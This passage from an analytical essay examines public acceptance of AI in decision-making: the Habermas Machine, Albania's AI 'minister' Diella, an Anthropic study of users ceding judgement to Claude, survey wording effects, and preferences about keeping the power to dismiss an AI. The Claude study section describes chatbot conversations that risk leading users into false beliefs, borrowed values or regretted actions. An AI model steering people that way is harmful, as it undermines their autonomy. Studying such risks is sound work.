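The Habermas Machine resembles coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts on humanity's predicted wishes, because both rely on forecasts of what people would endorse. But the Habermas Machine uses its forecasts only to prepare drafts that people can criticise or reject, which answers much of the objection that a predicted choice is not a real one. Persuasion remains a problem. When five people's views converge on a statement, they may have discovered what they had in common, or the wording may have changed their minds. If a superintelligence wrote the drafts,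 they could find it very hard to tell which.

Even a fair process leaves some people on the losing side. *AI and Collective Decisions* tested a visualisation of personal experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, that was meant to help them accept the result. All 181 participants saw a decision that went against their own preference. The visualisation made the decision seem more legitimate, and people who explored the accounts also understood other people's views better.

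In the Spanish experiment, losers were happiest when they knew least about how the AI had decided. This one suggests that they can also come to accept a decision by learning why other people wanted it. Both approaches might work, but only learning other people's reasons gives people something they could use to argue for a different decision next time.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's Diella shows how much an official announcement can differ from what an AI does. Diella, depicted as a woman in traditional Albanian dress, began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. That September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, made it a virtual minister and promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. He has since denied that it makes the final decisions.

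Diella never had the legal status of a human minister. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and operating it, so a human politician remains answerable for what it does. That formally answers the opposition's question about whom to arrest. The opposition also argued that the appointment was unconstitutional. In a video played to parliament, Diella said it was not there to replace people.

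In October 2025, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning AI assistants for his party's members of parliament. In December, Albanian prosecutors investigating suspected tender-rigging had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest.

The investigation concerned people, not the program, but it exposes a weakness in the promise of an incorruptible minister. A construction company can't bribe Diella, but it could try to bribe the officials who maintain the software or write the criteria for a tender. If these officials changed the weight given to price or experience, every decision could look impartial while favouring the same company. A superintelligence might catch them, but Diella is far less capable than that, and Albanians have yet to find out how they would feel about an AI that really ran procurement.

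### Handing judgement to a chatbot

Far more people already let AI influence their private decisions. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

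A woman might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, pressure her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife when she cares more about wildlife, or write a public comment for her that doesn't say what she thinks. Under this definition, relying on a machine is not a problem in itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has a satellite map has lost nothing important.

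One version of Claude removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as most requests for help with code, and a more capable version rated the risk of each of the three problems in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. No researcher read the conversations. In its summary of the research, Anthropic reports that severe risk appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, about 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and about 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70.

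People seldom write back to describe what they did next, so these ratings mostly measure risk rather than harm. Still, about 1 in 5,600 conversations showed signs that a user had acted against their own values. Some users sent romantic partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, and then regretted it. A typical remark was "it wasn't me". Personal subjects carried the most risk. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe for at least one of the problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

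The ratings behind these numbers are less precise than they look. In a sample that humans also rated, over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human's. But the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "mild" is within one level of everything except "severe". The rates for severe cases could therefore be fairly inaccurate.

Anthropic describes these users as "voluntarily ceding" their judgement. They asked Claude what to do or write, and usually accepted the answer with little argument. They also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than usual. Their ratings fell below average when there were signs that they had acted against their values. But people who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept giving good ratings, presumably because they still held those beliefs. User ratings therefore revealed a problem only when people realised that something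 had gone wrong.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been growing more dependent on AI, or the mix of people using Claude or sending in ratings may have changed.

Most people who give work to an AI still use their own judgement. Anthropic (2026) let outside researchers run their own studies of how people used Claude in April and May 2026. A Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But in nearly three-quarters of conversations the person set the direction, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of copying it. They often had to correct misunderstandings, which made them think harder about what they wanted. A superintelligence that understood every request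 perfectly would make these corrections unnecessary, but people would then have less reason to think about what they want.

### How wording changes survey answers

Surveys on replacing politicians with AI give very different results depending on the question. Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021) reports a poll of 2,769 people in 11 countries by IE University in Spain. In that poll, 51% of Europeans favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an algorithm. In a survey by the same university two years earlier, only 25% of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country.

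Opinion may have changed in two years, but the questions also differ. The 2021 question combined fewer politicians with more AI, so someone fed up with parliament could say yes without thinking much about the algorithm. The proposal also kept most of the human members. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026), by a philosopher at IE University, cites the 2021 poll as evidence of broad public support for AI in politics, which is more than this question can show.

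For *Democracy by algorithm?* (2025), Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed people in Britain and Japan in November 2024. They asked how far people would support using AI to help politicians over the next few years, and how far they would support using it to replace them. People answered on a scale from 1 ("Do not support at all") to 5 ("Support completely").

| Survey | What it asked about | Result |
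|---|---|---|
| IE University, Europe, 2019 | "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country" | 25% in favour |
| IE University, 11 countries, 2021 | Having fewer members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm | 51% of Europeans in favour; 69% of people in Britain against |
| Pickering and colleagues, November 2024 | "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" | Average of 2.12 in Britain and 2.48 in Japan |
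| Pickering and colleagues, November 2024 | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Average of 1.40 in Britain and 2.21 in Japan |

Nearly four in five people in Britain did not support the last idea at all, and almost half rejected even AI that helped politicians. The wording probably widened the gap. Only the statement about helping politicians included a promise of better decisions. The other included the word "robots", which may have made people think of science fiction. A fairer comparison would use a statement about an AI that makes better decisions than politicians do.

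Pickering and colleagues found no sign that people who distrust politicians are keener to replace them with AI. In Britain, trust in the government made no clear difference to support for replacing politicians, and in Japan people who trusted the government were slightly more willing to let AI take over. British graduates were more likely than other people to want AI to help politicians, but less likely to want it to replace them.

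The order of questions can also affect the answers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. When people thought about AI first, they became more critical of human recruiters. When they first considered that human recruiters might discriminate, they worried less about discrimination by AI. The experiment was about hiring, but starting a poll on AI government with a question about corrupt politicians could similarly make people worry less about AI.

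### From a removable adviser to a permanent ruler

In almost all of these cases, people could overrule the AI or stop using it. An authority had to approve the wind farms, parliament can dismiss Rama, and anyone who dislikes Claude's advice can close the chat. Acceptance of an AI on these terms is weak evidence that people would accept a superintelligence that nobody could remove.

This evidence could overstate or understate how many people would oppose government by a superintelligence. People may reject AI government today because they doubt that it would work. If so, fewer would reject it after seeing a superintelligence run hospitals well for ten years. A superintelligence could also give more people the results they want, and getting the result they wanted had the largest effect on people's satisfaction in Spain. But people who accept AI advice today may do so because an official can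 refuse it, and they might change their minds if officials lost that power.

Researchers could test this by adapting the method of Bartling and colleagues. Suppose a town must choose between two AIs to run its hospital: one that would prevent 90 deaths a year and that the council could dismiss at any time, and one that would prevent 100 but that nobody could ever dismiss. Researchers could adjust the 100 until residents found the two AIs equally attractive. The difference between that number and 90 would be how many more deaths a year residents would accept to keep the power to dismiss the AI.

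The answer would still be hard to interpret. The players in the original game knew the odds of each gamble, but the residents would have to guess whether the second AI would still be preventing deaths in fifty years. The chance that it might stop is one of the main reasons for wanting to be able to dismiss it. The residents would also be choosing for people who are not yet born. If they chose the first AI, they or their children could later switch to the second, but choosing the second would be permanent.
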